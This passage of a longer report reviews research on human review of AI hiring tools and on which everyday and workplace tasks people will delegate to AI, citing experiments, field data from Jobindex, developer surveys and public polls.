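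The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a similar experiment with 1,411 professionals who worked in HR or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done an arithmetic task or played a game that involved repaying a loan, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

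Some professionals chose without AI advice, while others got advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they followed its advice just as readily as the other group followed the fair AI's.

Neither group followed the advice very closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following its recommendations. The researchers describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

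But the advice changed whom professionals chose. When they worked without AI, they favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality, partly because people overrode it in favour of applicants they already preferred. So a reviewer can ignore a discriminatory tool much of the time and still pass on its bias, and can also add bias to the results of a fair tool.

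One explanation is that the generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one, at 91 percent against 85 percent in the hiring task. People whose pay depended on performance therefore had a reason to use it. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. An employer that wants its reviewers to stop discrimination probably has to tell them to, and not reward them for letting it through.

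### Recruiters at work

The best evidence in favour of human involvement comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. They can't see names, photos or genders. Since 2023, software has offered them 100 recommended candidates at the start of each search, which they can use or skip. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared the results for 58,765 vacancies. (Kaya works for Jobindex.)

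| How candidates were chosen | Women's chance of selection relative to men's (1 is equal) |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, with no recruiter | 0.70 |
| Recruiter skipped the recommendations and searched | 0.81 |
| Recruiter used the recommendations, then searched | 0.85 |

Recruiters who used the recommendations contacted a more balanced group than the AI or the other recruiters did. Most of the improvement came from their own later searches, where the ratio was 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the people they took from the AI's list.

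The recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, often according to how hard the vacancy looked, so the vacancies in the last two rows may differ in other ways. The ratios also compare women with men across the whole database, not among people qualified for each job, and Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired. Still, across a large amount of real work, people clearly made the outcome more equal than the software would have.

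These recruiters were using AI for advice, at L2. On average they looked at 106 CVs and contacted 23 people for each vacancy, and they could find candidates the AI had never suggested. A recruiter who receives a list of rejections and an "approve" button has a much harder job, because the applicants the tool undervalued are hard to spot among those it was right to reject.

Other recruiters may have less control than they think. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States who used generative AI. Most said they made the decisions and the AI only helped with minor tasks. But one used an AI filter for initial screening and felt no need to double-check whom it removed. Another could "almost blindly" send applicants to interview once an AI agent had approved them. She felt in control because she was still responsible and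 had told the agent what to do.

AI had often shaped the decision before anyone made it. Recruiters used it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring criteria, and then to summarise the interviews. One recruiter passed these summaries to the hiring manager and said that people very rarely went back to the transcripts. A manager who reviews a candidate without the transcript is comparing an AI's summary with an AI's criteria. They can disagree with the conclusion, but they cannot notice a good answer that the summary left out.

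The researchers contacted 560 people on LinkedIn to get 19 of these interviews, so the study can't show how common such habits are. It does suggest that "Who made the final decision?" is a poor question to ask recruiters, since nearly all will sincerely say they did. It would be better to ask what they read first and who wrote it.

### When a second opinion makes things worse

Even a reviewer who pays attention can reduce accuracy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

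When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI working alone. In one set of experiments, an AI correctly identified fake hotel reviews 73 percent of the time, people did so 55 percent of the time, and the two together reached 69 percent. With photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time and the two together reached 90 percent. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

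This can happen in screening. Suppose a tool judges 1,000 applications, and a reviewer catches 80 percent of its mistakes but wrongly overturns 5 percent of its correct results.

| Tool's mistakes | Mistakes the reviewer corrects | New mistakes the reviewer makes | Mistakes after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 80 |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 65 |
| 50 | 40 | 48 | 58 |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 53 |

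The same reviewer is very useful with the worst tool and harmful with the two best ones. Review stops helping when the tool's error rate falls below about 6 percent. This assumes that the reviewer stays equally alert with every tool, and Dell'Acqua's results suggest that they won't.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, and found a similar pattern. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better, people alone or AI alone. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Individual results also varied widely.

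A reviewer who rarely overrules the machine may still be useful to an employer. In the question-answering experiment *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people could compare AI responses before giving a final answer. The teams got 81.7 percent of the questions right, compared with about three-quarters for the best AI on each team and slightly more than a third for people alone. People helped mainly by recognising which AI answer was right, and only 7.7 percent of the final answers differed from both AI responses. A reviewer's rate of disagreement therefore means little unless we also know how often the disagreements were correct.

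For hiring, the averages are a bit too pessimistic in one respect, because they count all mistakes equally. If reviewers can reinstate applicants the tool rejected but can't reject those it passed, most of the mistakes they add will be extra interviews, which do little harm.

### Legitimacy and blame

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, has made the best-known case against relying on human oversight. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) cites his work as evidence that such oversight often becomes a formality. Green also argues that oversight rules can do harm by making flawed tools look legitimate. Suppose a tool marks down applicants who have missed work through illness. A legal ban would force the employer to find something better, but if the law only requires a recruiter to check the results, the employer can answer every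 complaint by pointing to the recruiter, who may correct very little. Green would instead require an institution to show, before using a tool, that it is suitable and that people can oversee it properly.

If the tool would be used anyway, a weak check can be defended as better than none, and at Jobindex people did improve on the software. But if the promise of review persuades a regulator or a works council to accept the tool, the fair comparison is with having no tool, and a weak check may not be enough.

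Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between hiring systems with different features. The value the job seekers placed on an appeal, an opt-out or an independent bias audit didn't follow the pattern expected if they cared only about correcting errors, so they seem to value such procedures partly for their own sake. This supports the view that applicants are owed a hearing even when the machine is accurate. Unfortunately, it also means that an employer might win their trust with an appeal that rarely changes the decision.

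Ben Wagner, whom SmarterArticles quotes, uses "quasi-automation" for systems in which people rubber-stamp a machine's decisions. Rules against solely automated decisions may not apply to these systems, because a person was technically involved.

The human reviewer may then get the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the system. If a manager approves a dismissal that software proposed only because it counted sick leave as idle time, the company can discipline the manager for carelessness and keep the software as it is, without requiring whoever chose to count sick leave that way to explain the choice.

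Elish's argument applies less well to employment law, where a wronged worker usually makes a claim against the employer, not the manager. But the employer can still blame the wrong person internally, and then nobody fixes the cause. It could avoid this by recording who chose the tool, who set its threshold and how long the reviewer had for each case.

### What would improve review?

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that a reviewer needs the time, information, incentives and engagement to contest a machine's output. Evidence on how to provide these is limited.

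Reviewers could record their own judgment before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a deliberate obstacle that makes people think before they accept an answer. It shows the employer how often the tool changes reviewers' minds, but it doesn't guarantee that they judge independently. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, even people who were highly confident in their first answer kept it only 38.1 percent of the time when the AI responses disagreed with them. They were often right to switch, since most of their first answers were wrong.

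An employer could also plant test cases, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans. It could take the applications of 20 successful employees, change the names, give them low scores and mix them with real rejections. If a reviewer overturns only five of these 20 rejections, the reviewer is probably also missing about three-quarters of the tool's real mistakes of that kind. Reviewers would also see errors more often, which should help them stay alert. None of the experiments described here tested planted cases, but the method is cheap and would be informative whatever the result.

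Extra time should help, but Wilson and colleagues gave everyone four minutes, so they couldn't measure its effect. At Jobindex, the groups of candidates became more balanced at each stage as recruiters looked more closely. Among recruiters who skipped the recommendations, women's relative chance was 0.69 for the CVs the recruiters saw and 0.81 for the people they contacted. Kaya and Bogers attribute this to more careful thought, though other explanations are possible.

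Reviewers also need to be able to disagree with the AI without harming their careers. An employer could stop counting overrulings against a recruiter's productivity, and investigate wrong approvals as seriously as wrong overrulings. Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether they had been right. But people may also overrule the AI to favour applicants like themselves, so the employer should ask for a short reason each time and check the totals by race, sex and age.

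Giving the person a different task from the machine's may work better still. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled separate parts of the work, although this is a correlation across very different experiments. For instance, a tool could check whether applicants hold a required licence while a recruiter reads their explanations of unusual careers.

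At Amazon's warehouse, human review would have been most useful well before the termination notice. A supervisor who checks a notice and finds six warnings on file has confirmed only the number of warnings. If one was unfair, perhaps because the worker's equipment had broken down, the supervisor would have to investigate something that may have happened 11 months earlier. Checking each warning within a day or two is much easier, because people still remember what happened.

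That would mean many more reviews, but not an impossible number. Reuters' *Behind Amazon’s 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) describes records from a site with about 5,300 employees. Checking 13,000 notices at ten minutes each would take about 2,170 hours, slightly more than one full-time job for a year.

Amazon could also reduce unfair warnings by changing the system itself. In 2021, it said it would average workers' time off task over a longer period. Such a change can prevent the same mistake for thousands of workers, including those whose supervisors would never have overruled the system.

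## Which everyday tasks do people hand to AI, and where do they stop?

Amazon's warehouse workers had no say in what the company's system could do. People can often limit what AI does in their own errands and office work, and several surveys have asked what limits they would set.

The widest-ranging study is by Wheeler and colleagues, who questioned 289 US adults between April and July 2026. They wrote 45 scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life, and each person rated one randomly chosen scenario per area. The main question was how much of the task people would want AI to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

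| Area | Two of the five tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels; tracking a lost bag | 2.40 |
| Communication | Scheduling appointments; translating | 2.37 |
| Learning | Practising a language; making flashcards | 2.26 |
| Household | Finding recipes; adjusting the heating | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling unused subscriptions; budgeting | 2.07 |
| Workplace | Preparing expense claims; reviewing job applicants | 1.96 |
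| Physical health | Keeping track of medication; looking up symptoms | 1.95 |
| Creative work | Writing stories or articles; editing videos | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Keeping a journal; finding ways to cope with stress | 1.51 |

A score of 2 means a moderate amount. Eight of the nine areas are within half a point of each other, so there is no sharp divide between tasks people hand over and tasks they keep. The exception is mental health, where 32 percent of respondents wanted AI to do none of the task, compared with 10 percent for travel.

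Respondents also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. For personal finance, 17 percent wanted AI to do the entire task and 19 percent wanted it to do nothing, so a bank that designed its agent for the average customer would annoy both groups.

The people in this sample like AI more than most Americans do. All of them had used it, 62 percent had a positive view of it, and 54 percent used chatbots or similar tools at least daily, compared with 24 percent of adults in Pew's survey. The general public would probably give lower scores. The order of the areas may change less, but nobody has checked.

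Wheeler and colleagues also examined which factors were linked to wanting more automation, after adjusting for the area of life and the respondent's background. Trust had the strongest association. People who trusted the AI agent completely wanted 1.9 points more automation than those who did not trust it at all, about twice the gap between travel and mental health. People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for the task or expected to save money. Those who were extremely worried that life would become less fulfilling wanted less, but only by 0.3 points compared with those who had no such worry. Concern about privacy made no difference after adjusting for the other factors.

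I'm wary of concluding from this that most objections are about how well AI performs, and that better AI could remove them, because people rated their trust and their wish for automation in the same sitting. Someone who hates the idea of AI writing their journal may well say they don't trust it to, even if they think it writes well.

### How many people ask for the last word?

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work while a person keeps oversight or final authority. Some answers fit this well, such as that of a respondent who wanted AI to find possible appointment times but ask before confirming one (L3).

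The researchers' own count gives the conclusion less support. Everyone who wanted at least a little automation described how AI should do the task. Of the 2,156 usable answers, 66.2 percent included a request for help or advice, 48.0 percent a request for AI to carry out the task, and 25.6 percent both. People explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override in only 8.8 percent of answers, about 190.

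The 25.6 percent who wanted AI both to act and to work with them didn't necessarily want to make the final choice themselves. A request like "explain my options and book the cheapest" would probably count as both, and it leaves that choice to the agent.

However, the question didn't mention approval. A person who writes "book me a cheap flight" may assume the agent will show them the flight before paying. So 8.8 percent is a minimum, and the true share could be far higher. The 0-to-4 scale doesn't measure this expectation either, because someone can want AI to do all the work of booking a flight and still expect to press "buy".

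Respondents thought that tasks needed a fair amount of collaboration, 3.24 on average on a scale from 1 to 5. However, the rating measures how much collaboration they believed success would require, not how much they wanted. Someone who answered "considerable" may just expect AI to get the task wrong on its own.

The answers are more informative about which tasks people would hand over. For scheduling appointments, 77 percent asked AI to do it for them. For support with emotional distress, 92 percent asked for help or advice, and one person wanted "a sounding board". On average, fewer than 60 people rated each task, so these figures are rough, but the difference is large.

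### Where software developers stop

Choudhuri and colleagues asked developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle and why. Three language models then placed each written answer on the five-level scale, at the highest level the developer would accept, and a majority vote set the final level. Two researchers coded a sample themselves and agreed closely with the models.

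A sample of 448 developers gave 1,535 coded answers. In 74 percent of the answers, developers accepted AI only up to L3, where they keep the right to approve. In 10 percent they accepted L4, where they give up approval but keep a veto, and in a larger share, 16 percent, they accepted L5, where they give up both.

Developers typically chose L3 for coding, testing and infrastructure, and L2 for system design and for work such as mentoring and communication. Many wanted no AI at all in mentoring, which one developer called "a human thing".

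The researchers counted an answer that fell between two levels as the lower one, which skewed the results towards low levels. About 8 percent of answers fell between levels. Even if all of these belonged above L3, 66 percent of all answers would still be at or below it.

Many developers insisted on approval, but few of Wheeler's respondents mentioned it. Developers may be more cautious because their mistakes affect other people's software, but I think the questions explain much of the gap. When people are asked how AI should do a task, they describe the task and leave out the limits they would give if asked what AI should not do. A better survey would describe all five levels and let people pick one.

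### Feeling responsible for a task and identifying with it

The developers also rated how important each task was, how much they identified with the work, how accountable they felt for the result, and how demanding the task was. The table shows how the odds of crossing each boundary changed when one of these ratings was one standard deviation higher. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

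| Rating of the task | Odds of letting AI act (L2 to L3) | Odds of letting AI decide (L3 to L4) |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | −5% | +5% |
| Identity | −11% | −22%* |
| Accountability | −18%* | −9% |
| Demands | −3% | +20%* |

These effects are modest. If a developer has a 26 percent chance of letting AI decide, identifying more strongly with the task lowers that chance to about 22 percent, and a more demanding task raises it to about 30 percent.

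In Choudhuri and colleagues' explanation of the results, developers who feel accountable are happy to hear suggestions, which they can ignore, but once AI produces the code, they are responsible for its errors. One developer said that approving a change "puts my name on it". Developers who identify with a task may let AI produce a draft but still want to make the judgments themselves. Heavy demands make developers more willing to hand work over, because checking also takes effort. One developer who loved coding was still ready to hand it over completely because there was too much of it.

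*AI Where It Matters* (2025), an earlier analysis of what appears to be the same survey, found that people were more open to AI support in work they felt accountable for and less open to it in work they saw as part of their identity. This may be because developers who answer for a release want AI to check it for mistakes but not to write it.

Feelings of identity and accountability each lowered the odds at both boundaries, which suggests that both make developers more protective. But the margins of error overlap considerably, so the data don't reliably support the claim that accountability matters more for acting and identity more for deciding.

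Individual differences were much larger than any of these effects. The ratings, the type of task and the developers' experience and attitudes together explained about 7 percent of the variation in accepted levels. Adding stable differences between individual developers raised this to 49 percent. Experience with AI and tolerance for risk explain a little of the difference between developers, but most of it remains unexplained. Two colleagues who feel the same way about the same task could easily accept different levels.

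### Handing over the work around the work

In *To Copilot and Beyond*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) used developers' answers to identify 22 AI systems that developers wanted and the conditions they set for them. The researchers call the pattern they found "bounded delegation": developers wanted AI to take over the assembly work surrounding their craft, but not the craft itself.

For example, developers wanted AI to notice when a code change made the documentation wrong and to draft a correction for someone to approve. They wanted it to plan a new colleague's reading and exercises, but not to replace a mentor. They would let it adapt a technical update for customers, but never send it. When a service failed, they would let it gather evidence for the engineer on call, but not change the live system on its own.

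The paper gives two reasons why developers keep some tasks from AI. Current tools are unreliable, so this part of the boundary may move as they improve. Developers also want to own their work and answer for it, and the researchers expect that part to stay. As evidence, they note that developers kept some tasks they thought AI could plausibly handle. The two reasons correspond closely to performance and principle objections.

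The survey is decent evidence of what developers wanted in July 2025, when coding agents were much weaker, but a single survey can't show what they will want once they have used better tools. "Never the craft itself" is too strong, because 16 percent of the coded answers accepted full automation, some of them for writing code.

The two Microsoft papers almost certainly analyse the same survey, so they also shouldn't count as separate confirmations. Both describe emailing 8,000 developers, receiving 1,193 replies and excluding the same numbers for the same reasons.

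Anthropic independently found much the same pattern when its AI interviewer talked to 1,250 professionals. Those in the general workforce wanted to keep the tasks that define their professional identity and delegate routine ones. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*, the most common hope, at 18.8 percent, was that AI would handle routine tasks and leave more time for meaningful work. Anthropic sells AI, though, and people who dislike AI are unlikely to volunteer for an interview with one.

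Another Anthropic survey covers actual use rather than preferences. The company's staff reported using its AI model, Claude, in 60 percent of their work, yet most said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 percent. This may reflect what Claude could do at the time as much as what staff wanted to keep for themselves.

### Beyond software

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025 about computer tasks from their own jobs. Workers first considered whether they enjoyed each task and whether they feared losing their job, then rated how much they wanted AI to do the task, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

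The average rating was above 3 for 46.1 percent of the 844 tasks. In the arts, design and media, the share was only 17.1 percent. One art director welcomed AI for tedious parts of the workflow but added, "No content creation." Across all occupations, workers were less keen to automate a task if they enjoyed it or feared for their jobs, though both correlations were fairly weak.

| Task | Average rating |
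|---|---|
| Tax preparers: schedule appointments with clients | 5.00 |
| Emergency dispatchers: maintain files relating to emergency calls | 4.67 |
| Payroll clerks: correct earlier errors in people's pay | 4.60 |
| Graphic designers: prepare illustrations or rough sketches | 1.71 |
| Editors: write stories, articles or newsletters | 1.60 |
| Ticket agents: trace customers' lost baggage | 1.50 |

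Lost baggage's place at the bottom is surprising because Wheeler and colleagues included it in travel, the area where people most wanted automation. Chasing a bag is a chore for a traveller, but a ticket agent may see it as a chance to help someone who is upset, or as a large part of the job they are paid for.

It could also be chance. The researchers collected at most about eight ratings per task on average. After they adjusted for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, only about 5 percent of the remaining variation was between tasks, and the rest came from workers rating the same task differently. The broad pattern is therefore more reliable than the position of any one task.

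Shao and colleagues also compared the workers' views with those of 52 AI experts. For 47.5 percent of tasks, workers preferred more human involvement than the experts considered necessary, which the researchers see as a possible source of friction. But the researchers had again asked how much collaboration the task would need, so many workers may simply have had a lower opinion of AI than the experts did. For about a quarter of tasks, workers saw less need for a person than the experts did.

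### Do people keep the most important tasks?

There is surprisingly poor evidence for the obvious explanation for all this, that people keep the tasks where mistakes would have serious consequences. Choudhuri and colleagues found that a task's importance predicted neither boundary. Payroll clerks were keen to hand over corrections to people's pay, where a mistake could leave somebody short of rent, while graphic designers wanted to keep their rough sketches.

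Wheeler and colleagues also found no independent link between how much automation people wanted and how much a task affected their "long-term well-being or identity". But the question combined stakes with identity, so it can't separate their effects. The analysis also held trust constant, which could hide an effect of stakes if people trust AI less when a mistake would be serious.

Stakes seem to matter when a mistake is hard to catch or undo. Developers accepted more autonomy in testing and security work than in coding. A missed security flaw can be very expensive, but other checks usually follow an AI security scan. The same developers refused to let AI make unsupervised changes to live systems, where a mistake could do damage at once.

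People more consistently keep work that expresses who they are or depends on a relationship. Mentoring, emotional support and creative work all rank low among the tasks people want automated, even though a mediocre sketch or an awkward conversation with a new colleague rarely does much harm. Many of these look like personal red lines, though we can't tell from the surveys how many people would keep them after using a much better AI.

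### What would a recruiter hand over?

Wheeler and colleagues included reviewing job applicants among their workplace tasks but did not report a separate result for it. The other findings suggest that recruiters would be more willing to let AI read applications than conduct interviews or give feedback. Reading 500 applications is repetitive and demanding, and it involves no contact with the applicants. Interviewing people and giving them feedback depend much more on a relationship, and recruiters probably see these tasks as a bigger part of who they are professionally.

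A busy recruiter would therefore hand over screening first and keep the interviews and the final choice. The HR respondent who wanted to keep AI out of final evaluations drew roughly the same line. This is a sensible way to lighten a recruiter's workload, but it gives AI the stage that eliminates 480 of the 500 applicants. An employer therefore shouldn't decide what its hiring software may do by asking recruiters which tasks they would like to keep.

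## Do objections fade as AI improves?

A recruiter who insists on making the final choice today might hand it over to a tool with a proven record, and an applicant who objects to today's software might accept a better version. If most people are like this, then most of the lines they draw depend on how good the AI is, even the ones they call red lines. A simple test is to describe a better AI to people and see whether their answers change.

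*Performance or Principle* (2025), a working paper by Simon Friis and James Riley, reports a survey of 2,357 US adults about a sample of occupations drawn from a list of 940. Each person rated an occupation once with today's AI in mind, and again imagining an AI that did the job better than people and cost less. Public support for automation rose from 30 percent of the occupations with today's AI to 58 percent with the better and cheaper AI. The Harvard Business School AI Institute summarises the paper in *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

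If people support using AI for a job once the AI improves, their objection was to its performance. To identify objections of principle, Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for a job is wrong in itself, whatever the benefits. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists some of the repugnance scores.

| Occupation | Moral repugnance (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
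| Clergy | 5.91 |
| Childcare staff | 5.86 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 |
| Judges and hearing officers in administrative cases | 5.62 |
| Athletes | 5.52 |
| Biostatisticians | 2.54 |
| Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| File clerks | 2.17 |

About 12 percent of occupations stayed off limits because people found automating them repugnant. Most of the examples involve care, faith or performing in public. The work of judges and hearing officers is the closest to hiring, since it also involves making decisions about people who didn't choose the decision-maker.

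Friis and Riley conclude that resistance to AI in most occupations comes from concerns about performance. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. The public opposed or was unsure about automating 70 percent of occupations with today's AI. Better AI won support for 28 of those 70 points, and repugnance accounts for another 12. The remaining 30 points are occupations that people wouldn't automate even with better AI, although they don't find the idea especially repugnant. Bakers and nuclear reactor operators seem to belong here, judging by the examples in SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026). Perhaps people didn't believe that AI could run a reactor safely, or they worried about the bakers' jobs. (Support may also have grown for some of these occupations without reaching a majority.)

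People objected much less to AI that helps a worker. According to SUFE, 94 percent favoured using today's AI that way, and nearly 96 percent favoured it with the better version. Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) reports a similar result from a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, in which 81 percent wanted a combination of human and AI to read medical scans, even when told that AI could outperform humans at it. Many people probably assume that two readers catch more than one, so this preference isn't necessarily a matter of principle.

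### Can people judge an AI they have never seen?

Someone who thinks a machine could never comfort a crying child will struggle to imagine one that does it better than a nursery worker. They may reject the imagined AI because they don't believe it could perform that well, and the survey would then record their doubt about performance as an objection in principle.

The survey could also make people look more flexible than they are. Respondents rated the same occupation twice, with only the AI's quality and price changed, which hints that their answer should change too. They also didn't have to consider their own jobs. Riley told Harvard's interviewer that people may become less comfortable once automation "actually starts happening". Because the imagined AI was both better and cheaper, the results can't show how much of the new support was due to quality.

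Each occupation received only about 25 ratings on average, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single job's score. An older survey, Boston University's *Survey* (2022), supports the result for clergy. It found that 22 percent of Americans thought it a good idea to replace the leader of a religious congregation with AI. The share was 35 percent among people aged 18 to 34 and 8 percent among those 55 and over. So a fair number of people would automate even the occupation at the top of the repugnance list, though young people may become more protective of their clergy as they age.

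### Would people apply for a job if AI did the choosing?

Pew has asked Americans about automated hiring since well before most of them had used a chatbot. Its surveys appear at first to show acceptance rising modestly.

| Survey | What people were asked about | Against | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Applying for a job where a program scores, ranks and hires people | 76% | 22% |
| 2022 | Applying to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions | 66% | 32% |
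| 2022 | AI reviewing job applications | 41% | 28% |
| 2022 | AI making the final hiring decision | 71% | 7% |

The first two rows look like a ten-point fall in reluctance, but the questions describe very different systems. In Pew Research Center's *Automation in Everyday Life* (2017), respondents read about programs that would hire applicants "without the need for human involvement", which is L5. The 2022 question covered any employer whose AI helps with the decision, which could be as little as L2. Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023), which reports the later survey, warns against comparing the two directly. (A Pew survey in 2018 asked about résumé screening and automated analysis of interviews, but in different terms again.)

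Pew's 2017 survey suggests how much the wording matters. In it, 57 percent of respondents said they would feel better if programs did only the initial screening and employers then held face-to-face interviews. A softer question could therefore easily have produced a ten-point fall even if nobody had changed their mind.

Many people who didn't want to apply in 2022 still thought AI had advantages. Forty-seven percent of all adults thought it would be better than humans at treating applicants the same way, and only 15 percent thought it would be worse. Since 66 percent wouldn't want to apply, at least 13 percent of adults must have believed that AI would treat applicants more consistently and still not wanted to apply. Only 3 percent of those who didn't want to apply mentioned fear of bias. By far the most common answer, at 44 percent, was that AI would miss the human side of applicants or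 that they preferred the human touch.

That answer combines the two kinds of objection. One man complained that AI would overlook patience and kindness, which a better tool might detect. A woman in her thirties didn't want to join a company without meeting her employer, which no tool could fix. Pew counted both as concern about the human factor, so we can't tell from its figures how many of these people would change their minds if AI improved.

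People who had heard more about AI in hiring objected less. Of those who had heard a lot, 52 percent wouldn't want to apply for a job where it was used, compared with 71 percent of those who had heard nothing. Familiarity might reduce objections, but the groups probably differed in other ways too. People with degrees were more likely to have heard about AI in hiring, and people with high incomes were more likely to favour its use in reviewing applications.

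### Has opinion softened since?

The available polls don't show that people have become more accepting of AI decision-making since 2022, even though AI has improved greatly in that time. If people mainly objected to poor performance, we might expect acceptance to have grown.

In July 2026, YouGov (2026) asked people in Britain whether it was acceptable for employers to use AI "to help narrow down job applicants". TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI* reports that 64 percent rejected it. In 2022, only 41 percent of Americans opposed AI reviewing applications, but another 30 percent weren't sure. Among those with an opinion, 59 percent were opposed. The two polls covered different countries and asked different questions, so they can't show that opposition has grown, but there is no sign that it has shrunk. Russians seem to feel much the same. In a poll by the job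 site SuperJob, 57 percent disliked automatic résumé screening and half wanted the law to ban it, according to 360.ru's *SuperJob*.

Polls that repeat the same question are available only for AI in general, and opinion has become more negative in all three of these:

- Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021.
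- Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, reports Quinnipiac's finding that 55 percent of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, an increase of 11 points in a year.
- The ONS, Britain's statistics office, found that 27 percent of adults disagreed that AI would benefit them, up from 14 percent in November 2023. The share who agreed barely changed, so most of the increase probably came from people who had been undecided.

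Over the year in which Quinnipiac recorded that rise, the share of Americans who used AI to research topics also grew, from 37 to 51 percent.

People can dislike AI in general and still want it to replace file clerks, so these polls don't refute Friis and Riley. But they do point to an effect the survey left out. In the survey's scenario, AI became better and cheaper and nothing else changed. In reality, better AI also threatens more jobs, and the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent in a year. This objection grows stronger as AI improves. It isn't quite an objection of principle either, because someone who fears unemployment might drop it if displaced workers had good jobs to go to.

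### What would change people's minds?

In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people to each consider five possible uses of AI, either professional ones, such as a lawyer or a primary school teacher, or personal ones, such as a nutrition planner. For each use, participants decided whether it should be developed, explained why, and named a condition that would reverse their decision.

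Of the answers, 53.3 percent mentioned how well the AI worked, 42.3 percent its effect on society, and 31.8 percent how people would use it, and an answer could mention more than one. For the professional uses, answers mentioned effects on society most often (50.6 percent), followed by performance (46.4 percent). One person would accept an AI that interviewed people about their eligibility for government support if it only screened applications and didn't make the decisions. This limit is based on the AI's role, so greater accuracy wouldn't change it.

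Acceptance varied with the job. About 83 percent of respondents wanted an AI developed for IT support, but only about 38 percent wanted one developed to teach primary school. Arguments from rules or values, such as "human interaction is better", appeared in 30 percent of the answers about the teacher, more than for any other use. The researchers suggest that people reason this way more often about uses they reject. Firm principles could lead people to reject a use, or people who already dislike it could cite a principle to explain why.

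Hardly anyone said that nothing would change their mind. But this isn't good evidence that red lines are rare, because the survey asked people to complete a sentence such as "Lawyer AI should not be developed if...", and most people will name a condition when a survey asks for one.

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to each rate 12 uses of AI from a set of 100. Participants ticked whether a use was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural, or likely to reduce accountability, then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. Hiring by AI without human review averaged 2.73, well below the neutral score of 4.

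Together, the five qualities predicted 91.4 percent of the variation in average acceptability between uses, while risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6 percent. These figures are probably too high, because someone who dislikes a use will tend to attribute every bad quality on the list to it. When the researchers corrected for this by averaging the perceptions of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, the five qualities still predicted 46.6 percent.

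Better performance should mainly make a tool seem less risky and more beneficial. For uses by organisations, the researchers' model links each drop of 10 percentage points in the share of people who call a use risky with a gain of about 0.16 points in acceptability. If better technology cut the share who consider AI hiring risky from 80 to 30 percent, the predicted acceptability of AI hiring would rise from 2.73 to 3.55. If the share who saw a benefit also rose by 50 points, the score would reach about 4.1, although the link with benefit was not statistically significant for organisations. Even improvements this large would only make people roughly neutral. Seeming unnatural or dishonest lowers a use's acceptability more than seeming risky does, and greater accuracy may not help with either. The model compares different uses at one time, so it can't prove that opinion of any one use would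 change this way.

For personal uses, by contrast, benefit was the strongest predictor of acceptability. That makes sense, because a recipe planner benefits the person who uses it, while a hiring tool mostly benefits the employer.

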